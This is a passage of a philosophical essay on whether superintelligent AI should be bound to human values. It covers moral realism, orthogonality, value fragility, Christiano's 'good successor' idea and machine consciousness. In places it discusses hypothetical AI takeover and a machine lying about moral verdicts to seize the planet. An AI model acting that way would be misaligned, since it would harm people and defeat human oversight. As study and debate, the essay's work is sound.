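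Elections or an expiry date could keep the inspectors answerable, but Bostrom's singleton has to be stable, since one lapse might release competitors that nobody could call back. Inspectors whom people can dismiss can't guarantee against such a lapse, so a guarantee may require a body that nobody can dismiss. As long as nobody knows how large a locust's advantage would be, starting with inspectors people can dismiss seems wiser. A permanent regime could be dangerous from its first day, whereas locusts become a danger only when someone can launch them.

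## Would a superior mind discover moral truth and act on it?

Anything powerful enough to restrain competition would need good values itself, and people disagree about which values are good. Some philosophers hope that a superior mind could settle the question. If there are moral truths, it might discover them as it discovers truths of physics, and then act on them without anyone having to bind it. This argument has three premises:

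1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would find out which ones.
3. A mind that found out would act on them.

If all three are true, binding such a mind to human values looks like a mistake. If the British Parliament of 1750 had permanently bound a superintelligence to Parliament's values, the machine might still be hanging people for theft. People today presumably have some mistaken values too, and a mind free to correct them should act better than one that had to keep them.

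Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination of these premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it and notes that philosophers dispute every part. *Superintelligence 9*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that even if it is true, whether humans would be safe depends on what the moral truth is.

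### Two senses of intelligence

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the usual case for fearing superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. People who predict that machines will escape human control mean general intelligence, which would exceed human ability in virtually every domain. People who claim that a machine could have any goal mean instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving a given goal. Humans reason about ethics, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence should be better than humans at asking whether its goals are worth having.

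Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, it could work out that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. To reach these conclusions, it must reason about far more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why such a program would never conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

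Häggström replies that the program could consider these ideas without accepting them. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. If "better" refers to some other standard, such as the Ten Commandments, the program could recognise that killing everyone would violate it, but not care. Only a standard with authority over every mind, whatever its goals, would help, and moral realists hope there is one. Häggström admits that his defence of orthogonality is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal like winning at Go. That assumption would be false if moral truth motivated every intelligent mind.

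Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what problem the army faces and may give up a battle to win the war. But everything the general reconsiders is a means to victory. However good a strategist she is, she may never ask whether her side deserves to win. The comparison shows that intelligent agents revise their instrumental goals, which Bostrom and Omohundro already believe.

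A machine that never questioned its final goal would lack an ability that most people have, but it could still escape human control through skill at planning, engineering and persuasion alone.

### How a paperclip maximizer might become good

Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) suggests how a machine could become ethical without starting from moral facts. Petersen starts with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because all the people have been turned into paperclips too. Designers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

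Learning a final goal raises the same problem as choosing one, because the machine needs an earlier standard to judge by, and that standard looks like its real final goal. Petersen answers that the machine can aim for coherence by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal.

He then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He takes an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, whose character Hortense is a version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

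Software can copy and rewrite itself, so a machine would find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks it would find no sharp line between its past self and its designers either. It would therefore treat its designers' purposes as relevant to its own goal, and would understand why they wanted paperclips and why they didn't want to become paperclips. The designers' goals also have no sharp boundary with other people's, so the machine would eventually look for goals that made sense of everyone's. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

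The argument's weakest step is the inference that a machine would care about its designers' purposes because it is continuous with them. Humans descend from fish through a long series of tiny changes, with no sharp line anywhere, but this gives nobody a reason to adopt the goals of fish. Likewise, a machine could know exactly where its goal came from and take no interest in its designers' purposes except as clues to what they meant by "paperclip".

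Coherence alone doesn't make an agent ethical either. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that it does, at least for agents who act on consistent principles. Allan Gibbard replied by imagining a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Petersen regards Korsgaard's view as highly controversial, so he needs the extra steps about descendants and designers.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. If his argument had six independent and equally likely steps, each would need to be about 82% likely for the whole argument to reach 30%. That 82% seems generous for the step from continuity to concern. He also makes an exception for goals too simple to need learning. He says people would still be in serious trouble if someone could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, and a machine with that goal became superintelligent.

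### Whether intelligence is enough to find moral truth

Humans are the only known creatures that argue about ethics, so their record is the best evidence about whether intelligence finds moral truth. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that if realists are right about what moral truth is, they can't explain how humans would have found it. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value. Ancestors who felt they should protect their children left more descendants than any who felt they should attack them. If humans had evolved more like lions, they might see nothing wrong with a male killing another male's young. Realists must say whether this process is related to moral truth, and Street thinks neither answer works.

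They could deny any relation between selection and moral truth. It would then be an astonishing coincidence if selection had pushed people towards the truth, like reaching Bermuda by letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Careful reflection wouldn't fix this, because people can assess some of their value judgements only by relying on others, and selection has influenced them all.

Moral realists could claim that natural selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths, just as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street prefers the simpler explanation that believing they should look after their children led people to do so, which helped their genes spread whether or not the belief was true. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

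A superintelligence would face this problem too. Natural selection didn't shape it, but something would still have to give it its first values. Training rewards a machine for behaviour that its developers like, or for predicting what humans write, and neither process detects moral truth. However long the machine reflected, it would still be testing some of those first values against others.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common reply, that Street's argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. Few people want to say that what the evidence supports depends on anyone's attitudes. This is a serious challenge to Street, but the two cases differ. An ancestor who reasoned badly about where the cliff edge was might have fallen off it. Being wrong about value carried no similar danger unless it also made people worse at surviving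 or raising children.

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to answer Street by drawing on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. As Crisp (2025) explains in a reassessment with the same title, they argue that selection favoured a general ability to reason because it was useful, and that this ability can also reach truths that never helped anyone survive. One of these, they think, is that each individual's good is equally important "from the point of view of the universe". Evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families, but not why anyone would accept this impartial principle. If the principle is true and reason can discover it, other rational beings should come to accept it too.

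But Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that the principle doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains loyalty to family, since a creature that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin is a reason to give up the belief in partiality, it is also a reason to give up the belief that pain is bad. A machine that kept only the impartial principle would treat everyone equally but wouldn't know whether torture harmed them.

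Feeling pain may be how people know it is bad, but a machine that felt nothing wouldn't have this evidence, however intelligent it was.

Optimists sometimes point out that a superintelligence would have to master mathematics, which isn't about physical objects either, and ask why ethics should be harder. One reason is that false mathematical beliefs can lead to contradictions, which intelligent minds are good at finding. Gibbard's Caligula, by contrast, has terrible values but never contradicts himself. A mind that started with the wrong values could keep making them more coherent without getting closer to the truth.

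Parfit hoped that moral views would converge, and argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles. Agreement among careful thinkers with very different starting points would be some evidence for moral truth, although copies of one machine would agree whether or not they were right. But according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, the act utilitarianism that de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend "gets left behind in Parfit's account of convergence". So even philosophers who expect reason to produce agreement disagree about which views it will lead to. Crisp thinks that agreement about right and wrong looks as distant as it did a century ago, and that philosophers who disagree with equally capable colleagues should suspend judgement. Superior minds might do better, but human history so far provides little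 evidence that they would.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Philosophers disagree about whether discovering moral truth would motivate a machine to act on it. Motivational internalists think a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation, whereas externalists think a person could make the judgement and feel none. The externalists' standard example is the amoralist, who agrees that cheating his customers is wrong and asks why that should bother him. Internalists often reply that he is only reporting that other people call it wrong, not judging it wrong himself.

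This question is hard to settle by looking at humans, because almost everyone cares about morality to some extent. A machine could be a clearer case. After reading everything written about ethics, it might predict the verdicts of wise judges better than the judges could, and use this skill to manipulate them. An externalist can say that the machine knows what is wrong and doesn't care, while an internalist would say that it hasn't made any sincere moral judgements. The machine is equally dangerous on either description.

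Internalism therefore helps the optimist less than it seems to. It guarantees that moral judgements motivate, but only because a mind that isn't motivated to act on them doesn't count as making them. The optimist still has to show that intelligence leads a mind to make such judgements, and being good at science and planning may not be enough.

Bostrom also argues that even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully comprehended them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack a faculty required for comprehending them. The orthogonality thesis could therefore hold even if moral realism is true. But if moral facts do motivate in this way, a machine that had the faculty would be motivated too. Nobody knows whether the abilities that let a machine understand physics and history would also let it comprehend morality. If they would, superintelligences without moral motivation might be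 possible but rare.

The motivation would also have to be strong. Häggström uses "internalism" for the claim that knowing the true morality compels a sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it. On the usual, weaker version, this knowledge provides only some motivation, so a machine with a faint concern for morality and an overwhelming desire for paperclips might still kill everyone. Because the Earth is a tiny part of the universe, sparing people might barely reduce the number of paperclips the machine could make, and then a faint concern could be enough. But the machine would start on Earth, so leaving the planet alone could delay it when delay mattered most.

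Even if moral realism is true, a machine that discovered moral truths might not act on them. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts that moral properties could be as real as other high-level properties, but says that realists have usually wanted more. Gibbard called the further property they wanted "conclusive to-be-doneness", which settles what to do. Without it, a machine might establish that an act was wrong, just as it might establish that a bridge was unsafe, and still perform the act.

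### Four possibilities

Whether people should leave an optimizer unbound depends partly on which account of morality is right. The table assumes that the optimizer is intelligent enough to discover any moral truths there are.

| If this view is true | What guides an unbound superintelligence | Leaving it unbound is |
|---|---|---|
| Realism with internalism | Moral truth, if it comprehends it and the motivation is strong enough | Morally safe, but perhaps not safe for humans |
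| Realism with externalism | Whatever goals it happens to have | Dangerous |
| Constructivism | Usually its own values after reflection | Dangerous, except on some Kantian versions |
| Anti-realism, with no moral truths to discover | Whatever goals it happens to have | Dangerous, and without moral support |

Realism with internalism is the best case for leaving machines unbound, but it also makes binding them to human values less harmful. If moral truth moves every sufficiently intelligent mind, a machine that starts with human values will replace the mistaken ones. A machine given the values of the British Parliament in 1750, for example, would soon have stopped supporting the hanging of thieves. Giving a machine human values at the start therefore does little harm if this view is right, and those values may be all that protects people if it is wrong. The same argument doesn't apply to binding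 by control, because people with mistaken values could still use an off switch to stop a machine from doing good.

If realism and externalism are true, a machine could know every moral truth and act on none of them. Someone would have to build it to care about moral truth and make sure it kept caring as it redesigned itself. Doing so would bind the machine, even if it later rejected many of the values people hold today. So a moral realist who accepts externalism has a strong reason to oppose releasing machines with whatever goals they happen to have.

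Constructivists think moral truths exist but depend on what someone would accept after reflection. On the version Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if they would judge that they do in reflective equilibrium, once all their judgements fit together. A paperclip maximizer that reflected perfectly and still wanted paperclips would then have every reason to make them, and people would have every reason to stop it. Korsgaard's Kantian version is more hopeful, because it holds that any consistent agent must respect other people. If she is right, an unbound machine could be about as safe as under realism with internalism, but Gibbard's Caligula makes her view hard to believe. Other constructivists might say that moral truth depends on what humans would accept after reflection. In that case, a machine that did what was right would be following an improved form of human values.

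Constructivism is anti-realist on the stronger definition of realism, so the last row of the table is for people who deny that there are any moral truths to discover. If they are right, human values can't be wrong for failing to match a moral truth, and a superior mind can't find out that humans have a duty to step aside. People could still discover that their values conflict or depend on factual errors. Someone who supported hanging thieves only because they thought it prevented theft should change their mind if it doesn't.

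Anti-realism also implies that no moral truth requires people to bind machines. But a mother can want a machine not to kill her son, and act on that wish, without a moral truth to support it. Anti-realists can also still make moral judgements. Häggström quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who considers himself just as certain as the realists that stomping on babies is wrong.

Even if anti-realism is true, things still matter to people, including whether they and their children survive. So people could lose something by acting as if realism were true, contrary to the objection that nothing would matter in that case. Acting as if realism were true also wouldn't mean releasing machines unless the premises about discovery and motivation were true too. If each of the three premises had an independent 60% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 22%. Häggström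 similarly concludes, without using particular numbers, that the possibility that moral truth will guide a superintelligence lowers the risk of catastrophe but doesn't remove it.

### Building a machine to do what is right

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers giving a machine the final goal of doing whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. Its designers wouldn't need to know which moral theory was correct, and the machine could correct their moral mistakes. If it concluded that there was no suitable moral truth, it could instead do what humanity would want after reflection, or shut itself down.

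This proposal keeps most of the appeal of the argument from moral truth without relying on intelligence to produce moral motivation. But a designer would have to give the machine a goal that stays fixed while everything else about the machine changes, and the goal's meaning comes from human language. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* describes Street's argument that other communities could have used their moral words for different properties. A machine told to do what is "right" would therefore have to find out what humans refer to by that word, or what they should refer to.

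In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) doubts that ethical behaviour is as hard to implement as Bostrom thinks. He may be correct that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could learn what people mean by "right". The difficulty would then be making the machine care about that rather than about something that coincided with it during training, such as its developers' approval.

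A machine whose only concern is to do what is right would also be odd. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about others. A good friend visits you in hospital because you are ill, not because she wants to do what is right and has concluded that visiting is right. If a machine protected human lives only because it believed morality required it, a change in its moral theory could suddenly end that protection. Bostrom also considers the less demanding goal of doing what humanity would want after reflection, unless that would be morally wrong. The machine would then follow human values wherever morality left the choice open.

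### If morality condemned human survival

Bostrom recognises that the moral truth might be terrible for humans. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example, in which hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering ultimately matter, turns out to be true. It might then be right to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so a machine that did what was right would kill everyone. Bostrom's less demanding goal wouldn't help, because a theory that requires people to maximise pleasure forbids everything except the best available action.

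Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it. They add that if the claim were true, "risk" would be a strange word for extinction. But humans would still naturally call something that would kill them a risk.

Bostrom suggests that people might agree to let almost the whole accessible universe become hedonium but keep the Milky Way. On his figures, this would leave about a hundred billion other galaxies for pleasure and give up roughly a billionth of one per cent of the total. A strict hedonistic utilitarian should still object, because a whole galaxy could contain an enormous amount of pleasure. To keep it, people would have to put their own survival slightly above what this example assumes is the moral truth. Häggström notes that they would have this choice only if moral truth didn't automatically control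 the machine, since otherwise the machine would convert the Milky Way too.

Some realists would accept extinction if morality really required it, as Singer did in his reply to Williams. But before acting on a machine's verdict that it does, people would have to decide whether to believe it. Suppose they initially think there is a 1% chance that morality requires human extinction, and a machine that answers moral questions correctly 95% of the time tells them that it does. The chance that the machine is right is then only about 16%, because mistaken verdicts of this kind would be about five times as common as correct ones. The chance would be lower still if the machine might be lying, since a machine whose goals involved taking over the planet could give the same answer.

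People could ask for the machine's reasons, have independently built machines check them, and wait. If the universe's resources will last ten billion years, waiting a thousand years would use up about one ten-millionth of that time. But people could wait only if the machine accepted their refusal even when it was convinced they were morally wrong.

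## Would a future without human values contain anything of worth?

A machine could be right to replace humanity only if it had something better to put in its place. People who oppose binding AI to human values often picture a galaxy of strange beings who think, create and enjoy themselves in ways no human could follow. Yudkowsky would welcome that galaxy too, but in *Value is Fragile* he argues that people won't get it by giving up control of the future. He expects a future with "almost nothing of worth" unless future minds inherit human morals in detail, along with "metamorals" (the standards people use to revise their morals).

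### Losing one value

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but doesn't mind repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted to feel it was making discoveries, but didn't care whether they were real, could spend eternity in a pleasant delusion. A mind that cared about discoveries but not about experience might make real ones with nobody there to enjoy them.

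Boredom is also harder to specify than it sounds. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, reproduces a summary of Yudkowsky's thinking: people don't want to get bored with breathing, but they do want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game, and changing the shade of its pixels shouldn't make it count as a new game.

Yudkowsky argues that a capable mind would need only efficient exploration, not something like boredom, to avoid getting stuck. Suppose a machine can choose among a thousand experiences and tests each for a year. Over a billion years, the tests take up a millionth of its time, and it can spend the rest repeating the best one. A sensible machine might explore for much longer, since the world may keep changing. But it would be exploring as a means and could stop once it had nothing useful left to find, whereas a person who had seen every film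 ever made would still want a new one.

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- **Human values are fragile.** A future that lacked one of several important parts of them would be nearly worthless by human standards.
- **All value is fragile.** Without detailed inheritance from human values, almost nothing of worth would exist by any standard.
- **Intelligence forms good values unaided.** A sufficiently capable mind would come to want worthwhile things wherever it started.

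Someone who expects unbound minds to create a good future has to deny that all value is fragile in this sense, but can accept that human values are fragile as long as something else is worth having. They don't have to believe that intelligence forms good values on its own, but if they don't, they need another source for those values, such as luck, competition or training on human writing.

Yudkowsky infers that all value is fragile from the fragility of human values, because he thinks the standard for telling improvement from decay exists only in human brains. A moral realist would reject this inference. Yudkowsky also denies that intelligence would supply the missing values, and *Complexity of value* explains why. Natural selection favoured ancestors who got practical questions right, and their descendants could work out general relativity because finding the truth has a simple core that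 carries over to new problems. According to the complexity thesis, values have no such core, so a mind that learned some of them correctly couldn't work out the rest from those.

### How much a mistake costs

Whether losing one value would make a future worthless depends on how values combine. Suppose a machine divides ten units of resources between joy and variety. On one view, the worth of the result is joy multiplied by variety, so either is worthless without the other. On another view, it is the square root of joy plus the square root of variety, so each has some worth alone, but each additional unit adds less. An equal split is best on both views.

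| What the machine does | Joy | Variety | Worth if the two multiply | Worth if the two add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights both correctly | 5 | 5 | 100% of the best | 100% of the best |
| Gives joy slightly too much weight | 6 | 4 | 96% | 99% |
| Ignores variety | 10 | 0 | 0% | 71% |

Leaving out variety is catastrophic only if a future's value is the quality of its experiences multiplied by their variety, and people disagree about that. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith mentions friends who are content with the idea of repeating the best experience forever. On either view, getting the balance slightly wrong loses little value. Katja Grace, who questions the usual argument in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are quite special ways of being slightly wrong. A machine that learned from millions of descriptions of human life seems more likely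 to misjudge how much variety people want than to miss the idea of boredom altogether.

The best argument for a more general fragility is about extreme optimization. Children may enjoy sweeter lunches more when the choice is among ordinary school lunches, but a cook who searched every possible lunch for the sweetest would serve a bowl of sugar. Sweetness stops being a good guide to enjoyment when the search extends far beyond the lunches the cook has seen. Similarly, a machine's goal could match human values in every familiar case and still produce a worthless result when the machine rearranged a galaxy to achieve it.

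This is a serious danger, but Carlsmith doesn't think it proves that values have to match exactly. Whether they do depends on when the two goals diverge, which the argument doesn't establish. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives the example of image-recognition systems, which make some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use outside their training conditions. Alien motives might also work well enough, though an image-recognition error is usually easier to correct than a mistake on the scale of a galaxy.

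### When humans fail the same test

If tiny differences in values ruin the future, then the differences among humans are a problem too. Carlsmith cites Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for many stops and then end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to an extreme, utilitarianism might fill the universe with drugged rats, and religious morality might fill it with people singing hymns in giant jewelled cubes.

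Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could define it slightly differently, and each might find the other's ideal universe worthless. Carlsmith extends this logic to a single person, whose values may change a little after reading a book or falling in love. Someone who took strict fragility seriously could then trust only their present self with the future, though neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this.

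Anyone who stops short of that conclusion has to say how much difference in values is tolerable. If the differences between humans are small enough, some machines' differences from us might be too, so a machine couldn't be condemned just because its values aren't exactly human. If even human differences are too large, no human should have unchecked control of the universe either. In both cases, Carlsmith thinks much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent that takes over everything and optimizes it as hard as possible. People with different values already live together without anyone having that power.

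A commenter on Carlsmith's essay notes that population growth adds people whose values differ from one's own, yet few people would feel better off among 800 million humans than among 8 billion. This is a good reply to the idea that every new agent with different values is a threat, but it is less reassuring about agents who have nearly all the power and don't care what happens to anyone else. A balance of power between machines that maximize staples and machines that maximize thumbtacks would also leave little room for music. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but don't need to rule everything.

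### When an unaligned machine would be a good successor

In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?*, Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, the future under a good successor must be worth more than 90% as much as the future under an aligned AI.

Many people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. Christiano thinks this comes from comparing AI to children, and that comparing it to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe, pursuing something like profit long after its last customer had died. It would be satisfying its preferences on a gigantic scale, but it's far from obvious that this would be good.

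He therefore separates two questions that compassionate people may confuse: whether an AI's own welfare matters morally, and whether the world would be better if the AI got what it wanted. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* compares the first question to the one people ask about animals, which deserve consideration if they can suffer. But people can owe a dog kind treatment without wanting the world arranged as a dog would like it. Likewise, a prisoner's suffering gives his guards a reason to treat him decently, but not to help him take the revenge he dreams about.

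An AI's lovable appearance is weak evidence on either question, because developers will be able to optimize machines to attract sympathy. Christiano worries about a PepsiCo-like AI that is better than humans at seeming human, in a world where anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster.

He finds better evidence in an AI's origin and conduct. He thinks a mind that came from the same range of evolved civilisations as humans would be particularly likely to be a good successor. Small changes, such as planets 10% smaller than real ones, probably wouldn't matter. To show how conduct could count, he describes a procedure that he admits is wildly impractical:

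1. People simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation that is close to building its own AI.
2. They check whether that civilisation would hand its world to simulated strangers rather than run a serious risk of extinction.
3. If it would, they give it control of the real world. If not, they try another.

If every civilisation did this, generous ones would in effect swap worlds, and selfish ones would gain nothing. If one civilisation in ten passed the test, people would need about ten simulations to find a successor. Christiano adds that people can't rule out being inside such a test themselves, which would give them a selfish reason to be generous.

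The test would have to detect civilisations that only pretended to be generous, and he grants that the argument depends on how well it could do so. The argument also offers little reassurance about the AI systems that companies build, since being trained for useful work is very different from evolving in a society of vulnerable creatures. A civilisation could also be generous to strangers in a crisis and still use the stars for something of little worth.

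Christiano calls a machine "aligned" if it tries to do what its operators want. A good successor might share many of people's values without taking orders from them, so an unaligned machine could still have human values. This is a reply to the objection that a machine good enough to trust with the universe is already aligned.

At the time, he guessed that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover 25% of the expected value lost by building it. He said that more thought could move this figure to zero or above 90%. He still strongly prefers aligned AI, even to an unaligned AI that is probably a good successor, because aligned AI would leave people free to hand over control later. Building a good successor is his plan B in case alignment proves too difficult.

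*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people dismiss unaligned futures because they picture a paperclip maximizer or a machine with random preferences. That is a fair criticism of some of Christiano's readers. Machines that learn from human writing could pick up much of what humans care about, even if they never obeyed anyone. But their future would then be worth having partly because they had inherited human values, which Yudkowsky says a worthwhile future requires.

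### Respecting minds without giving them the galaxies

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith asks what people owe to minds whose goals they find pointless. He imagines a sect of humans who are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and who spend all their spare money on paperclips that they keep at home. By ordinary liberal standards this is their own business, and people who prefer happiness to paperclips have no right to seize the paperclips and spend the money on something more fun.

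Carlsmith then supposes that the members of the sect are unusually clever and hard-working. They come to own most of the economy through honest trade, and they will eventually turn most of the reachable galaxies into paperclips. Everyone else will be safe and will have far more than people have today. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from murder. People may use force against someone who breaks into their house to kill them, but if they only dislike a rival's plans for an empty galaxy, they may do no more than compete for it fairly.

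Tolerance has limits even in private. Parents may not abuse their children at home, and Carlsmith thinks people likewise won't be allowed to create suffering digital minds on their home computers. But he argues that if someone woke up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers who neither suffered nor enjoyed much, they should probably leave most of it alone.

Carlsmith would also give some machines a say. Yudkowsky once proposed having a powerful AI do what humanity would want after reflection. Carlsmith thinks that if machines with moral standing exist by then, not being human isn't a good enough reason to leave them out. Having different values isn't enough either, since that would also exclude many humans.

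This is a strong case against enslaving minds or destroying them for being strange, but a much weaker one for leaving optimizers unbound. Carlsmith's example works because he stipulates that the paperclip sect will always respect other people's lives and property. That respect is itself a human value, and the one everyone else most needs such powerful neighbours to have. He also warns that a society could keep every contract and pass every law democratically while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared from it. If people want those things to last, somebody with power has to care about them.

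### Whether anyone would be there

A future could meet every condition so far and still contain no conscious experience. The usual example is Bostrom's "uninhabited society", in which unconscious modules run a thriving economy. In *Superintelligence* he calls such a society a Disneyland without children, because nobody is there to enjoy what it produces.

An AI could be conscious without having good values. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might be conscious and still fill the galaxies with objects that feel nothing. In a discussion of *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, one participant notes that conscious beings won't necessarily do good, even for other conscious machines. Another replies that a future with vast numbers of conscious, unaligned AIs could still be wonderful. That could be true if the AIs' lives went well, but consciousness alone doesn't ensure that they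 would.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* reassures readers that "zombie" forms of higher intelligence would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. That would require consciousness to help a mind compete, and no unconscious process to provide the same help as efficiently. Pain, for example, keeps an injured animal from walking on a broken leg, but a robot can protect a damaged leg with a strain gauge and a line of code. Evolution may have given animals experience because that was the solution available to brains, much as it gave birds feathers, though aircraft fly without them. If experience used even a little energy and did nothing that a more efficient process couldn't do, competition would favour the zombies.

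Effective accelerationists could say instead that consciousness comes with intelligence once a system is large and complex enough. Advanced zombies would then be impossible, so competition wouldn't need to eliminate them. Some philosophers do think that any system that processes information as a human brain does would be conscious, but competition may favour machines that process it very differently. The 2024 language models that Shiller and his colleagues assessed could already write essays and computer programs. If those models weren't conscious, as the evidence tentatively suggested, useful abilities can develop a long way without consciousness. Consciousness might still arise in more advanced systems, but that possibility is a poor reason to give machines control of the galaxy.

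People could deliberately try to build conscious successors, but Bradley and Saad (2025) warn in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that developers need to avoid both creating dangerous unaligned systems and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. As people become more certain that a successor is conscious, they have to be more careful about how they constrain it.

Carlsmith is less sure that consciousness deserves so much weight. He imagines aliens who examine human brains and announce that humans aren't "schmonscious", because human minds lack some feature the aliens prize. Humans would hardly accept this as grounds for mistreating them. He suspects that today's concept of consciousness may not survive scrutiny, and would rather err on the side of respecting any sophisticated agent with preferences. That seems a wise rule for dealing with minds that already exist. When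 choosing what to build, though, he too wants to get right whatever matters about consciousness or something close to it.

### Human values under another name

Those who argue against binding advanced optimizers to human values usually name something valuable that the future would contain. Lumpenspace mentions understanding and beauty, Goertzel mentions joy and growth, and Faggella mentions new kinds of experience. Others admire the complexity of advanced civilisations. None of these values refers to humans, so they can look like neutral standards.

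Complexity, knowledge and experience look less neutral when examined in detail. A screen of random static is about as complex as a picture can be, since no shorter description would reproduce it, but nobody hopes for a future full of static. A machine could gain a vast amount of knowledge by recording the position of every grain of sand on every planet, and experience includes agony. People hope for complexity that rewards attention, knowledge that explains something, and experience that is good to have and doesn't repeat itself forever. Yudkowsky gives a very similar list of what people who call themselves cosmopolitan would miss: sentient beings who enjoy their lives, learn, discover and choose freely. He says that being cosmopolitan removes only the goals that look obviously human, and leaves many others that people no longer notice.

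The successionist can reply that a value held by humans needn't be unique to them, just as arithmetic isn't parochial merely because humans do it. Any mind with goals has a use for knowledge, and creatures that learn from reward and punishment may well develop something like pleasure and pain. In the discussion under *Value is Fragile*, one participant rated an evolved alien species' chance of having pleasure and pain as high, of craving steady novelty as medium, and of having a sense of humour as low. For a paperclip maximizer that had grown out of self-improving code, the ratings were medium, low and low.

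These guesses suggest that the reply works for minds with a history like ours, which might share many of our values. A mind with a very different history would value knowledge as a tool, as nearly every agent does, and might stop valuing it once its work was finished. Moral realism wouldn't remove this difference unless knowing that beauty is good also moved such a mind to create some.

The objection that successionists rely on human values doesn't show that humans must survive or stay in charge, because artificial minds could love music and learning as much as people do. But the objection does give anyone who wants such successors a reason to pass those loves on to them, which Yudkowsky would call inheritance.

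A fixed list of today's values would be a poor way to pass them on. Conitzer expects a superintelligence to have options that humans couldn't have imagined and that don't fit neatly into human concepts. A hunter-gatherer might pity people who have no campfires, until someone explained central heating and telephones. The hunter-gatherer valued warmth and company, and these inventions provide them better. Yudkowsky thinks future minds should also inherit metamorals, partly so that they can make discoveries like this about value.

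A defender of unbound minds could avoid relying on human values by accepting whatever those minds do, even making paperclips. One reader of Christiano's essay comes close to this view, saying that he would prefer not to be turned into paperclips but could still be happy that an extinct human civilisation had left a permanent mark on the universe. But he is still relying on a human value, the desire to leave a mark, which a paperclip maximizer wouldn't share.
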